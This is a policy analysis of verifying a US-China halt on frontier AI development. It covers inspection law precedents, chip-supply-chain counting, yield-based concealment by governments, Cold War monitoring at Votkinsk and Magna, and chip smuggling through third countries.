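Reciprocity would do little to address this objection, because American data centres do not run on Chinese chips and China could not switch them off in return. Chinese-made hardware would help much more, since the United States would no longer control the switch. Any monitoring would still have to send Washington some information, but the two governments could negotiate what to send, which is easier than proving the absence of a hidden function. China has supplied equipment for international verification before. Its Ministry of Foreign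 Affairs says that it donated two Chinese-developed detectors for noble gases, which can leak from an underground nuclear explosion, to a test-ban inspection exercise in 2014. If China supplied the hardware, the United States would be the side that had to trust the other's equipment.

### A frozen lead

*Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on 12 September 2026 for a global slowdown, Chinese state media denounced the idea as a ploy to delay China's AI development. A foreign ministry spokesman complained more vaguely of "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Amodei had made the accusation easy to level by also arguing for a ban on sales of chipmaking equipment to China and a crackdown on chip smuggling. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, cites an earlier op-ed in state media that made the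 broader complaint that the United States was conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

The same article estimates that China has one-seventh of America's computing power. Under a halt, American companies could therefore keep running about seven times as much AI as Chinese ones, with whatever economic and military benefits that brings. The draft treaty's restriction on research into more efficient AI chips could also hurt China more than the United States, if it stopped Chinese designers before they had matched Nvidia's current chips.

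Whether a halt would favour the United States depends on what would happen without one. A halt would keep China from falling further behind if the American advantage in computing is about to pull US models far ahead, but it would stop Chinese laboratories from catching up if they are now closing the gap. According to a Stanford figure from March 2026 quoted in the Fudan analysis, the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. Trump rejected Amodei's proposal because "we're leading China in AI" and he wanted to keep that lead. Each side therefore suspects that a halt would make it lose the race, though at least one of them is probably mistaken.

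Western proposals lend some support to the charge that verification serves export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes checks on where controlled chips are, who uses them and for what, mainly to help the US Commerce Department enforce its rules. It adds that the same mechanisms "could also help monitor future international agreements on AI". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) would add an inspection regime to the existing export controls, so that only countries with certified regulation could import advanced chips. The plan also includes a joint AI project between the United States and its allies, which leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase. The charge is weaker against MIRI's version, because China would be a founding member and the controls would apply to countries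 that stayed out.

A chip register raises a more practical problem, because a complete list of the advanced chips in China would include those that arrived in breach of American law and identify the companies that hold them. China is unlikely to provide such a list unless the United States promises not to use it for prosecutions or new sanctions.

Reciprocal inspections and Chinese-made hardware would not resolve this objection, which concerns how the agreement affects the balance of power and who may use the data. Beijing has often asked for relief from chip controls as a condition of talking about AI. In September, an adviser to the Chinese government suggested that it might no longer feel the need to, since Chinese laboratories had released so many impressive models since April. But people whom the Asia Society's researchers met at Shanghai's AI conference in July still named export controls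 and trade blacklists as their main grievance, and the goodwill signal they most often requested was the removal of companies from those lists, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Confidence could also make China less willing to accept a halt, because it has more to lose by stopping if it expects to catch up.

### What Chinese scholars propose

Dong Ting, also of Tsinghua, comes closest of any Chinese scholar to endorsing verification in public. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, complains that American safety terms have "quietly doubled as tools of industrial policy", and that Beijing can't separate tests built around American companies' closed models from those companies' interests. But Dong also argues that AI should follow the example of the Cold War superpowers, which verified each other's promises without waiting for trust.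 Dong's proposal would address much of the worry about American control. The checks would be continuous, independent and jointly designed, and would use cryptography to prove what a system had done without exposing the model or its data.

Other scholars are more cautious. Xiao favours starting with emergency contact points and a joint technical working group. *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition* (Lu and Cai, 2025) recommends closer cooperation on risk research but only crisis management in the security field, where a halt would need the most intrusive checks. A commentary in China-US Focus, a Hong Kong-based website, reports that many in China think formal cooperation on sensitive technology carries more risk than benefit while distrust is so deep. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University expects little beyond a statement of principles and thinks concrete joint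 steps might need "some accident or crisis" first.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, is the most substantial joint work so far. Lu Chuanying, the first author of the 2025 article, is one of several Chinese co-authors. The Chinese and Western co-authors agree that verification could allow the two countries to cooperate more, and they call for research and development on mechanisms that both countries would trust. They add that acceptable arrangements will need more testing and the involvement of public authorities. For the sites that worry Washington most, those authorities would have to include the Chinese army. Dong's proposals concern AI developers who submit their models for testing, so they do not address a military laboratory that denies having a model.

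## What the United States would itself refuse to open

Inspections under a halt would be reciprocal, so Chinese inspectors would ask to enter American laboratories, including military ones. Since the 1990s the United States has repeatedly limited what foreign inspectors may see on its territory, and those limits are the best available guide to what it would refuse again.

### What China would need to see

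*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists what inspectors would do under an AI agreement, all of which China could ask for in the United States. They would measure the size of data centres and the output of chip factories. At AI developers, they would interview staff, audit documents and training records, and perhaps review code.

The first problem for the United States would be its private laboratories, which hold stronger models than they release. They could keep using those models under a halt, but China would struggle to tell an old unreleased model from one trained after the halt began. If an American company released a much better model a year later, it could claim to have had the model all along. Chinese inspectors would need a record of every strong model that existed on the first day of the halt, released or not.

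The limits on training would also apply to classified government computers, and the same companies serve both civilian and classified customers. Anthropic fell out with the Department of Defense in 2026 but still supports the use of its models for foreign intelligence, according to the *Texas Law Review* note *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*. An analyst in Beijing could describe this overlap much as Washington describes China's civil-military fusion.

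American companies also own groups of data centres abroad, called cloud regions. A forbidden training run there would matter as much as one in Virginia, but the US government can't admit Chinese inspectors to another country's territory.

### The president's power to refuse

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one member can request a challenge inspection of another at about twelve hours' notice, and the other cannot refuse, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). American law contradicts this. A section of the 1998 act that implements the convention, now in the U.S. Code, lets the president deny a request to inspect "any facility in the United States" if he determines that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". A possible threat is therefore enough. The section's only limit is that a refusal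 must be "consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", which the president also judges.

The U.S. Congress's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* contains several smaller restrictions. The president can object to an inspector, and no court can review the objection. An FBI agent must accompany every inspection team. Inspectors may look at research data only if the convention requires it, and they may not send samples to a laboratory outside the United States. The U.S. Senate (1997) had already demanded the rule on samples when it approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions.

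A Chinese law with the same wording would let Beijing turn inspectors away from any data centre it liked.

### The nuclear exclusion

The United States made a broader exception for its armed forces when it accepted an Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The protocol took effect in January 2009 and opens American civil nuclear sites to more reporting and short-notice visits. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Additional Protocol to the U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, it excludes access to "activities with direct national security significance to the United States" and to associated places and information. The implementing law provides that no current or former Defense or Energy Department site of such significance "shall be declared or be subject to IAEA inspection".

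The same law forbids inspectors to take environmental samples unless the president first finds that sampling in the United States would help the agency catch undeclared nuclear work in countries without nuclear weapons. Congress added that "setting a good example of cooperation" does not count as help.

The Department of Defense interprets the exclusion broadly. *DoD Instruction 2060.03* (2019) applies it to sensitive places that the department owns or leases, to military programmes it funds, and to other facilities whose location or connections could give inspectors a view of those places or programmes. Officials exclude a site until they have enough information to decide about it. A procurement rule, *National security exclusion*, directs programme managers to carry out a security assessment when a contractor has something to report, and notes that the United States may declare exclusions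 "unilaterally".

Under similar rules for AI, Washington could keep inspectors out of a commercial data centre because the Pentagon rents a hall in it. American officials fear that Beijing would use the same excuse.

However, the nuclear precedent is lenient. The U.S. Code's *Findings* on the protocol call American participation "completely voluntary", because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States as a nuclear-weapon state. Nobody expected the IAEA to establish that the country had no bombs, so excluding the bomb factories did little harm to the treaty. Under a halt, a similar exclusion would keep inspectors out of the places that worry the other side most.

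The United States has accepted much more from a rival when it wanted the same access in return. Under START I, a nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union and later Russia, each country stationed inspectors around the clock at some of the other's facilities. The inspectors could search any vehicle or container large enough to hold an item that the treaty limited, as Wasil and colleagues describe. The later New START treaty replaced the permanent monitors with periodic visits and data exchanges.

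### Why Washington rejected the bioweapons protocol

Governments spent six and a half years negotiating a protocol to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. On 25 July 2001, the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told them in Geneva that the United States would not support the text, even with changes. His speech, the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), explains why in detail.

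Mahley's main argument was that inspections were unlikely to detect weapons work. Almost any sizeable biology laboratory could do such work, and he put the number of relevant American sites "in the thousands, if not the tens of thousands". Inspectors could visit only a small and nearly random share of them. American officials had also concluded that even the most intrusive visits physically possible would not produce useful information.

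He also argued that the visits would endanger legitimate secrets. The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks, so it had the most to lose from declaring it. A drug company's total capacity can reveal the size of its market, and its equipment layout can reveal why it produces more cheaply than its rivals. A company that hid these things during a visit, as the draft allowed, might look guilty.

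Supporters of the protocol had a more modest aim than Mahley's test implied, which was to make a cheating government less sure that it could hide. The United States was also responsible for some of the protocol's weakness, since Mahley acknowledged that the text included several American demands on biodefence. He conceded that some conditions the Senate would insist on "would theoretically allow abuse", but said that the United States did not abuse them. China could give the same assurance about its own exemptions, but Washington would not accept it. Politics that year may also have contributed to the rejection. CBS News' *U.S. Rejects Anti-Germ Warfare Pact* reported that Washington was already facing criticism for rejecting initiatives on climate change and small arms.

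Mahley's argument about detection applies to only part of an AI halt. He thought inspections worked for chemical weapons because the ingredients come from a limited number of recognisable plants. Large data centres are also limited in number and recognisable. Algorithm research is more like biology, since it can be done in almost any office with a few computers. The lower the two governments set the limit on training, the more small sites they have to cover and the stronger his objection becomes.

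### Searching private companies

Private companies do most American frontier AI development, and the Fourth Amendment protects them from unreasonable searches. Courts generally require a warrant to search business premises when the owner objects. The Supreme Court has allowed exceptions for a few closely regulated trades, such as liquor and firearms. Frontier AI would be hard to count among them today because the national AI framework of 2026 opposes any new federal body to make rules for it, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026). A law strict enough to enforce a halt might change that.

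Congress did not rely on the exception for chemical plants. Under the 1998 act, officials must first ask the owner, who may refuse "for any reason or no reason". What happens next depends on the kind of inspection:

- For a routine visit to a declared site, the government applies for an administrative warrant. It has to show that the site is subject to inspection and that inspectors chose it under the agreed rules. It needs no evidence of wrongdoing, and the judge must issue the warrant promptly.
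- For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.

The nuclear law, also in the U.S. Code, uses administrative warrants too. When the protocol requires access within two hours, officials may enter without a warrant or consent "to the extent such access is consistent with the Fourth Amendment", which leaves a court to decide when such entry is constitutional.

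Routine warrants would suit periodic visits to declared data centres better than permanent monitoring, because each warrant has to state what inspectors may examine and when they must finish. Challenge inspections are a bigger problem. If China suspected an American company and the company refused entry, American officials would need enough evidence to persuade a judge, and much of it would probably have to come from Beijing. Chinese intelligence would be reluctant to supply it. The US Senate was similarly reluctant in 1997, when it barred the government from giving intelligence to the chemical weapons inspectors without elaborate precautions.

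Washington might try to avoid all this by making consent a condition of federal contracts. The 1998 act forbids that for chemical inspections, since the government may not require anyone to waive a constitutional right to obtain a contract or any other federal benefit. Congress could write a different rule for AI, but it would also need to set larger penalties. The nuclear law fines anyone who obstructs a visit up to $25,000 a day, or about $9 million a year, which would have bought fewer than 300 H100s in 2025.

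### Model weights and training methods

AI companies would have a stronger reason to refuse than chemical companies did. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the finished model, whereas a rival who steals a chemical process still has to build the plant. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Training methods are harder to protect than weights in one respect, because an expert inspector can remember them. The number of chips in a run and the way engineers connect them may also reveal secrets, as a factory's layout would.

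A halt would change the value of these secrets. Stolen training methods would be of limited use while both countries kept the agreement, but would become valuable as soon as it collapsed. Stolen weights would be useful immediately because running existing models would remain legal.

The 1998 act provides two remedies if inspectors leak a company's secrets. A company that makes an initial case that this happened can claim compensation from the US government, which then has to disprove the claim and cannot plead sovereign immunity. If a foreign government knowingly helped, the president must also impose sanctions on it for at least five years, including a ban on arms sales. Neither remedy would work well for AI. Compensation for a frontier model could run to billions of dollars and would not get the leaked copies back, and China has been unable to buy American arms since 1989 anyway. Companies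 would probably insist that inspectors be kept away from the weights entirely.

### American and Chinese refusals compared

Both governments want to keep inspectors away from military sites, and both distrust accusations based on secret intelligence. China opposed the use of spies' reports in the test-ban treaty, and the American demand for probable cause would block many Chinese requests. Chinese scholars defend secrecy by arguing that openness harms the weaker side more, whereas on the American side Mahley argued that the country with the biggest programme has the most to lose. Both can be right, since inspections might reveal where China is vulnerable to attack and also help others copy America's strengths.

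The United States and China have conflicting positions on export controls. China wants relief from them, whereas the US Senate required the president in 1997 to certify that the Chemical Weapons Convention did not oblige the United States to weaken its export controls, and Mahley called attempts to trade such controls for a bioweapons protocol "flatly unacceptable".

The biggest difference between the two countries is that an American company can refuse an inspection even if the president wants it to go ahead. The company can make the government go to a judge and later sue for damages. A Chinese company is much less likely to defy an order from Beijing. China could therefore open a commercial site faster, but it could also order everyone there to hide something. Chinese officials may suspect that Washington is behind an American company's refusal. A court delay would matter most for computer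 files, which a company can delete while a judge reads the application. Moving ten thousand chips takes longer and is easier to notice, so access rules for American companies should rely on checking hardware where possible.

### Would Washington accept this clause?

A designer can test any proposed clause by asking whether Washington would accept it at its own sites. For example, *Article IX* of MIRI's treaty proposal, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, would place "embedded auditors" in selected high-risk organisations, including some that used to do AI research. Nothing in the chemical or nuclear laws is comparably intrusive. The START monitors stayed for years, but they checked what left a site and did not sit in on research.

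| Clause in a halt | Closest American practice | Would Washington accept it at home? |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic visits to declared commercial data centres | Routine chemical inspections | Probably, with warrants when owners refuse |
| Permanent monitors at the gates of declared sites | START I | Possibly, if China admitted American monitors too |
| Auditors inside AI companies | None | Probably not without a new law and strong protection for secrets |
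| Challenge inspections that nobody can refuse | The president's power to refuse | Very unlikely at military sites |
| An exemption for any site the armed forces use | The nuclear exclusion | Yes |

The military exemption passes the test but would still ruin the agreement, because Beijing would get it too. Washington therefore has to judge each clause both as the country that Chinese inspectors will visit and as the country that relies on the same clause to verify China's compliance.

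## Counting chips, including those China makes itself

Verification would start from a baseline declaration, in which each government lists the location of every AI chip it has on an agreed date. Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors can make this list believable, either by comparing it with what they find in the buildings or by monitoring the factories. Cameras and seals can then keep track of the listed chips. The declared total also has to match the number the factories made.

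The closest model is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987. They listed their missiles and launchers as of 1 November 1987, and had to update the lists within 30 days of the treaty taking effect and every six months after that. They also had to report each movement of a missile within 48 hours of its arrival. Inspectors then carried out more than 150 baseline inspections in eight weeks, according to an official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The same timetable could work for chips, but inspectors could check only a sample because there are millions of them.

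The two sides would also need to agree on whether the declaration counts chips or dies, the individual pieces of silicon inside them. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for its whole Ascend line of AI chips, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Each 910C contains two dies, so 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 such chips, and mistaking dies for chips would double the count.

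### From design to server

An AI chip passes through five stages, and they are not equally good places to count.

1. **Design.** Nvidia and Google design chips in the United States. China has Huawei, then Cambricon, the chip arms of Alibaba and Baidu, and several startups, according to CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), a paper from a Slovak institute for Asian studies. There is nothing to count yet, but the design tells inspectors how many dies and memory stacks each chip needs.
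2. **Wafer fabrication.** A factory prints many copies of the logic die, which does the calculating, on a silicon wafer 30 cm across. TSMC does this for Nvidia and SMIC does it for Huawei. Inspectors can count wafers, but some of the dies on each one don't work. The share that do is the yield.
3. **High-bandwidth memory (HBM).** Memory makers stack thin memory dies on top of one another to feed data to the logic die quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate this business, and China's CXMT and the smaller XMC are starting to enter it. Each chip design takes a fixed number of stacks.
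4. **Packaging.** A plant mounts the logic dies and the memory on a common base and tests the result. This is the first point at which a complete AI chip exists as one object that can carry a serial number.
5. **Servers.** Assemblers put the chips on boards and into racks. These are easy to count, but by then a cheat has had several chances to divert the chips.

Different companies' records provide a check on the number of American-designed chips. Nvidia's sales should agree with TSMC's output and the memory makers' deliveries, so firms in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea would all have to falsify their books consistently to produce a false total. Beijing would still want great accuracy because Nvidia's output is so large. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s. An error of one per cent would be 230,000 H100-equivalents, about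 a quarter of what Huawei will make that year.

### What outsiders know about Chinese output

Until recently, foreign suppliers' records also covered much of Huawei's production. A teardown of the 910C, its best chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Those stocks are running out. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, published in September 2025, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC dies to be gone within nine months. Epoch AI expects Chinese firms' stockpiled foreign memory to last only until some time in 2026. American company records will also cover a shrinking share of the chips in China, since analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese designs to take nearly all of that market.

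Export controls also produce some information, because sellers of factory equipment have to know their customers. Besi, a Dutch maker of machines for joining dies, reported that China's share of its sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. That suggests Chinese firms are investing heavily in stacking dies, but it doesn't show how many chips they make. Chinese suppliers are also replacing foreign ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*, some are already shipping tools for assembling HBM.

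In the most detailed estimate for 2026, Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at 1.5 million Ascend chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. It worked out how many chips each source of memory, the scarcest component, could support.

| Ascend model | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
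| 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The median is just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing output, and the top of the confidence range is 6 per cent. The total matches the 1.5 million that Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. But half of the total, the 950PR figure, comes from a report of Huawei's own plans, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems.

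The figure for Chinese HBM is uncertain. It rests on a SemiAnalysis estimate that CXMT would increase its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches the higher rate only at the end of the year and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. These assumptions cut the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, but it may still be too high. CXMT had aimed to launch its HBM3 memory in the first half of 2026 but had not placed orders for mass production, according to Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. Downing (2026) reported in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Downing also reported that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source, which a baseline declaration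 would have to identify.

Other estimates vary widely. In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* used 2 million Huawei chips in 2026 as a "very aggressive" assumption. Its equally aggressive figure for 2025 was 800,000, supposedly double the highest public estimate. But in May 2025 the bank Mizuho had already predicted 700,000 for the year, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025), and Epoch AI now thinks 800,000 is about right. Cambricon would add 500,000 in 2026 if it meets the target reported in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

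These are good-faith estimates of the output of companies that often talk about their plans. At its September conference, Huawei even admitted that it can't make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Under a halt, companies would have a reason to say less.

### How yield can hide chips

Suppose SMIC truthfully declares that it processed 100,000 wafers for AI chips in a year. At 80 dies per wafer, that makes 8 million dies, and each chip needs two working dies. If 30 per cent of the dies work, they yield 1.2 million chips, and if 50 per cent work, they yield 2.0 million. A government that achieved the higher yield but declared the lower one could keep 800,000 chips off the list, even though inspectors had accounted for every wafer. If these were 910Cs, they would equal about 650,000 H100s, several times as many as in the largest covert site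 considered earlier.

The figures are realistic. A leaked Morgan Stanley note put SMIC's production for Ascend chips at 7,000 wafers a month in 2025, or 84,000 a year, with a yield of 30 per cent, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. Mizuho also estimated a 30 per cent yield, and Bloomberg reported about 20 per cent for Cambricon's largest dies. Outside estimates of wafer numbers differ too. SemiAnalysis thought Ascend production might need up to 20,000 of the 60,000 wafers a month that SMIC could produce for advanced chips in 2026.

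A chip's design affects the count as much as the yield does. A wafer holds about 80 of the 910C's dies, which measure roughly 665 square millimetres each. Huawei shrank the die to about 400 square millimetres for the Ascend 950, so about 140 fit on a wafer. Smaller dies are also less likely to contain a defect, and a production line with a 30 per cent yield on the old die should reach nearly 50 per cent on the new one. The same 100,000 wafers would then yield about 3.4 million chips, though each is less powerful than a 910C. Inspectors who counted wafers without knowing which design was on them could misjudge the number of chips by a factor of almost three.

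Counting finished packages avoids this problem, because inspectors don't need to know the yield if they can count the chips that pass the final test. A miscount of half a per cent on 1.5 million Ascend chips would leave 7,500 unaccounted for, or about 4,400 H100-equivalents. That is less than a hundredth of the gap that uncertainty about yield could leave, but it is still enough for a covert training run above the draft treaty's limit.

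A package count covers only the packaging plants on the list, so a cheat could send working dies to another one. Counting memory stacks helps, since each 950DT contains four. A hidden stock of 800,000 of these chips would need 3.2 million stacks, about three times as many as the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM contain. So for now, a shortage of memory makes a very large hidden stock of 950DTs unlikely. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to be starting 100,000 HBM wafers a month by 2028, and the shortage will then be much less reassuring.

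A count of HBM would also miss every 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's output this year. The 950PR seems to use memory similar to phone memory, which China makes in far larger quantities than HBM. It has the same logic die as the 950DT but much lower memory bandwidth. Huawei designed it for one stage of running models, so it would be poorly suited to training, though probably still usable. The packaging plants are the only practical place to count these chips.

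### What each method gives away

| Method | What inspectors would learn besides the count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company records | Customers and prices, and the yield if the records cover both wafers and chips | A government can order several companies to falsify matching books |
| Tool and materials accounting | Factory capacity and clues to the manufacturing process | Limits only the number of wafers |
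| Cameras and seals at packaging plants | Output of each model and the speed of the line | Misses undeclared plants |
| Resident inspectors at factory gates | Shipping schedules, possibly including military deliveries | Workers could carry chips out in a bag |

Tool and materials accounting may be the worst of the four methods for China, even though inspectors could do much of it from purchase records. SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it builds up fine patterns in repeated passes with older ones. The amount of light-sensitive chemical it uses per wafer would help an expert work out how many passes it makes, which American export-control officials would very much like to know. In return, inspectors would get only an upper limit on the number of wafers made, which leaves the yield problem unsolved. The method is more useful for looking for undeclared factories, since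 each one would need lithography machines that somebody had sold, moved or built.

China also has reason to keep its yield secret. Washington could use it to judge how well its export controls work, and competitors could use it to work out what Huawei's chips cost to make. But China can't prove what happened to every die without revealing its yield, because anyone who knows how many dies entered a plant and how many chips came out can calculate it. A reasonable compromise would be to count packages and memory stacks but not wafers. Some working logic dies might then sit in a warehouse undeclared, but no one could use them to train AI until a plant packaged them.

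Cameras would suit that compromise. Inspectors could mount them at the end of the test line to record finished chips getting serial numbers and going into sealed boxes. The machines further up the line should stay out of view. Epoch AI describes Huawei's plans for faster chips over the next few years as relying largely on better packaging, so the packaging equipment there is sensitive too.

### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

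The United States and the Soviet Union first tried permanent monitoring under the INF Treaty, which let each keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants. START I later included it too. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, more than 1,000 kilometres inside the Soviet Union, and Soviet inspectors watched a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah, owned by a private company, Hercules. The monitoring ran from July 1988 to 31 May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA).

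At Magna, the Americans put a two-mile fence around the plant and built a single road for any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile or its longest stage. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left each week, according to the history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet inspectors could watch all the departures and walked along the fence at random times. They used a tape and a rod to measure cargo, but only if it was big enough to be the first stage of a Pershing II missile. That threshold was at first 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. The treaty gave the inspectors rights at the boundary, so Hercules could keep making rocket motors inside without showing them how.

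Votkinsk posed a harder problem, because the factory had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. To tell them apart, the Americans brought an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage inside the closed railcar, according to the Federation of American Scientists history. Inspectors outside a Chinese chip plant would face a similar task, since the same SMIC production lines can make both phone and AI chips. A phone chip may have a die of about 140 square millimetres, while the Ascend 950 has two dies of 400 square millimetres each, so die size alone would distinguish many legal chips from those on the register.

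Crews took almost a year to install the basic system at Votkinsk, and CargoScan was not ready for use until January 1990. Soviet officials then objected to its safety, its data tapes and the procedures for running it. On 1 March, they refused to let the Americans scan a railcar carrying a missile out of the plant. After a standoff of more than a week, the Soviets moved the railcar out of the American compound and sent two more past the machine. Secretary of State James Baker protested formally. Experts from both countries spent five days at the plant and agreed on new procedures, and by the end of the month the Americans were scanning railcars, according to the Federation of American Scientists history.

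That dispute came after the two governments had signed a detailed memorandum on these matters in December 1989. For a halt, the two sides would be wise to test any scanner together before the agreement depends on it. The START I negotiators listed the permitted equipment item by item, as the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* shows. Inspectors should also have a simple fallback, such as the measuring rod that kept Votkinsk under some control while the scanner was idle.

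Chips would be harder to guard than missiles, mainly because they are small. Inspectors at Magna could ignore most vehicles because a rocket stage wouldn't fit in them, but 10,000 AI chips would probably fit in a van. Guards would have to check every vehicle and bag, which is why cameras at the test line matter more than checks at the gate. A box of 25 wafers, which two people could easily carry, holds enough dies for 300 to 500 chips in the yield example.

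Inspectors would also have more factories to monitor. Huawei is building its own, which could eventually produce more than the comparable lines at SMIC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Reciprocal inspections would be awkward too, because TSMC does most of its work for Nvidia in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory. Sending Chinese inspectors there would create a diplomatic problem unrelated to AI.

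### Reconstructing past production

Inspectors who arrive in 2027 can't watch chips that left the factory in 2025. They can work backwards from parts, as Epoch AI did to find out how much foreign memory Huawei still had at the start of 2026:

- Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before American controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei.
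- In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, so the finished chips contained about 6.1 million stacks.
- About a fifth of chips fail during packaging and take their memory with them, which raises the number used to 7.6 million.
- The remaining 2.8 million stacks would go into 350,000 more 910Cs, of which 280,000 would work.

Small changes to the assumptions shift the estimate a lot. If Huawei got 90 per cent of the stockpile, it could make about 410,000 more chips. If only 75 per cent of chips survive packaging, as industry sources told the think tank CSIS, the number falls to about 215,000.

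Logic dies provide a second check. Huawei's production in that period would have needed about 1.9 million dies. The TSMC purchases that the Pentagon reported would just about cover that, since CSIS also puts them at more than 2 million dies, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. But SMIC was making Ascend dies at the same time, so either Huawei still had many unused dies at the end of 2025, or it made more chips than Epoch AI estimates. Inspectors with access to SMIC's and Huawei's test logs could probably determine which. They would also need proof of what happened to broken or scrapped chips, which few owners will have kept.

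The baseline should also include unfinished chips. Tom's Hardware reports a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three at TSMC. At 1.5 million chips a year, about a million would be in production when the halt began.

### Signs of a false declaration

The clearest warning sign would be a chip in a data centre whose serial number isn't on the register. Deliveries of more memory than the declared chips need would also be a warning sign, although some of the excess could be factory spares or replacements for stacks broken during packaging.

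An unusually low reported yield might be another sign. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 per cent of a phone chip's small dies work, only about 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work on the same line. By the same rule, about 35 per cent of dies the size of those in Huawei's Ascend 950 should work. If SMIC reported 15 per cent, inspectors could reasonably ask where the other dies went. China would have to disclose some yields for this test, which is a reason to save it for cases where the package and memory counts already disagree.

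Revenue is a weaker guide to how many chips Huawei makes. The company expected $12 billion from AI chips this year, or $8,000 each for 1.5 million chips, while Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT costs about $20,000. The more likely explanations for the gap are that the 950PR is much cheaper, that Huawei keeps some chips for its own data centres or that the revenue forecast is out of date, but an analyst looking for fraud might suspect that Huawei sells far fewer chips than it makes and hides the rest. Baker and colleagues would add interviews with staff. People who run a test line would at least know whether it worked on nights when the declared output was zero.

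## Smuggled chips and computing rented in third countries

Even a perfect count of the chips in American and Chinese data centres would leave two gaps. Intermediaries have moved American-designed chips into China in breach of export controls, and the owners have good reason not to declare them. Companies from both countries can also rent computing in a third country, where the chips appear in neither government's declaration.

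Renting chips is a cheaper way to break a halt than buying them. If H100s run at 40 per cent of capacity, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, that costs around $2 million. Buying 1,000 chips to do the same run in a month would cost about $31 million, and the buyer would also need a building and a power supply.

### The Megaspeed affair

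American officials suspect Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, of helping to move Nvidia's most powerful chips to China, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. No court has ruled on the allegation, and no charges or court filings were public on 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

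According to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026), the investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024, when Commerce noticed suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement contains no finding that any chip reached China.

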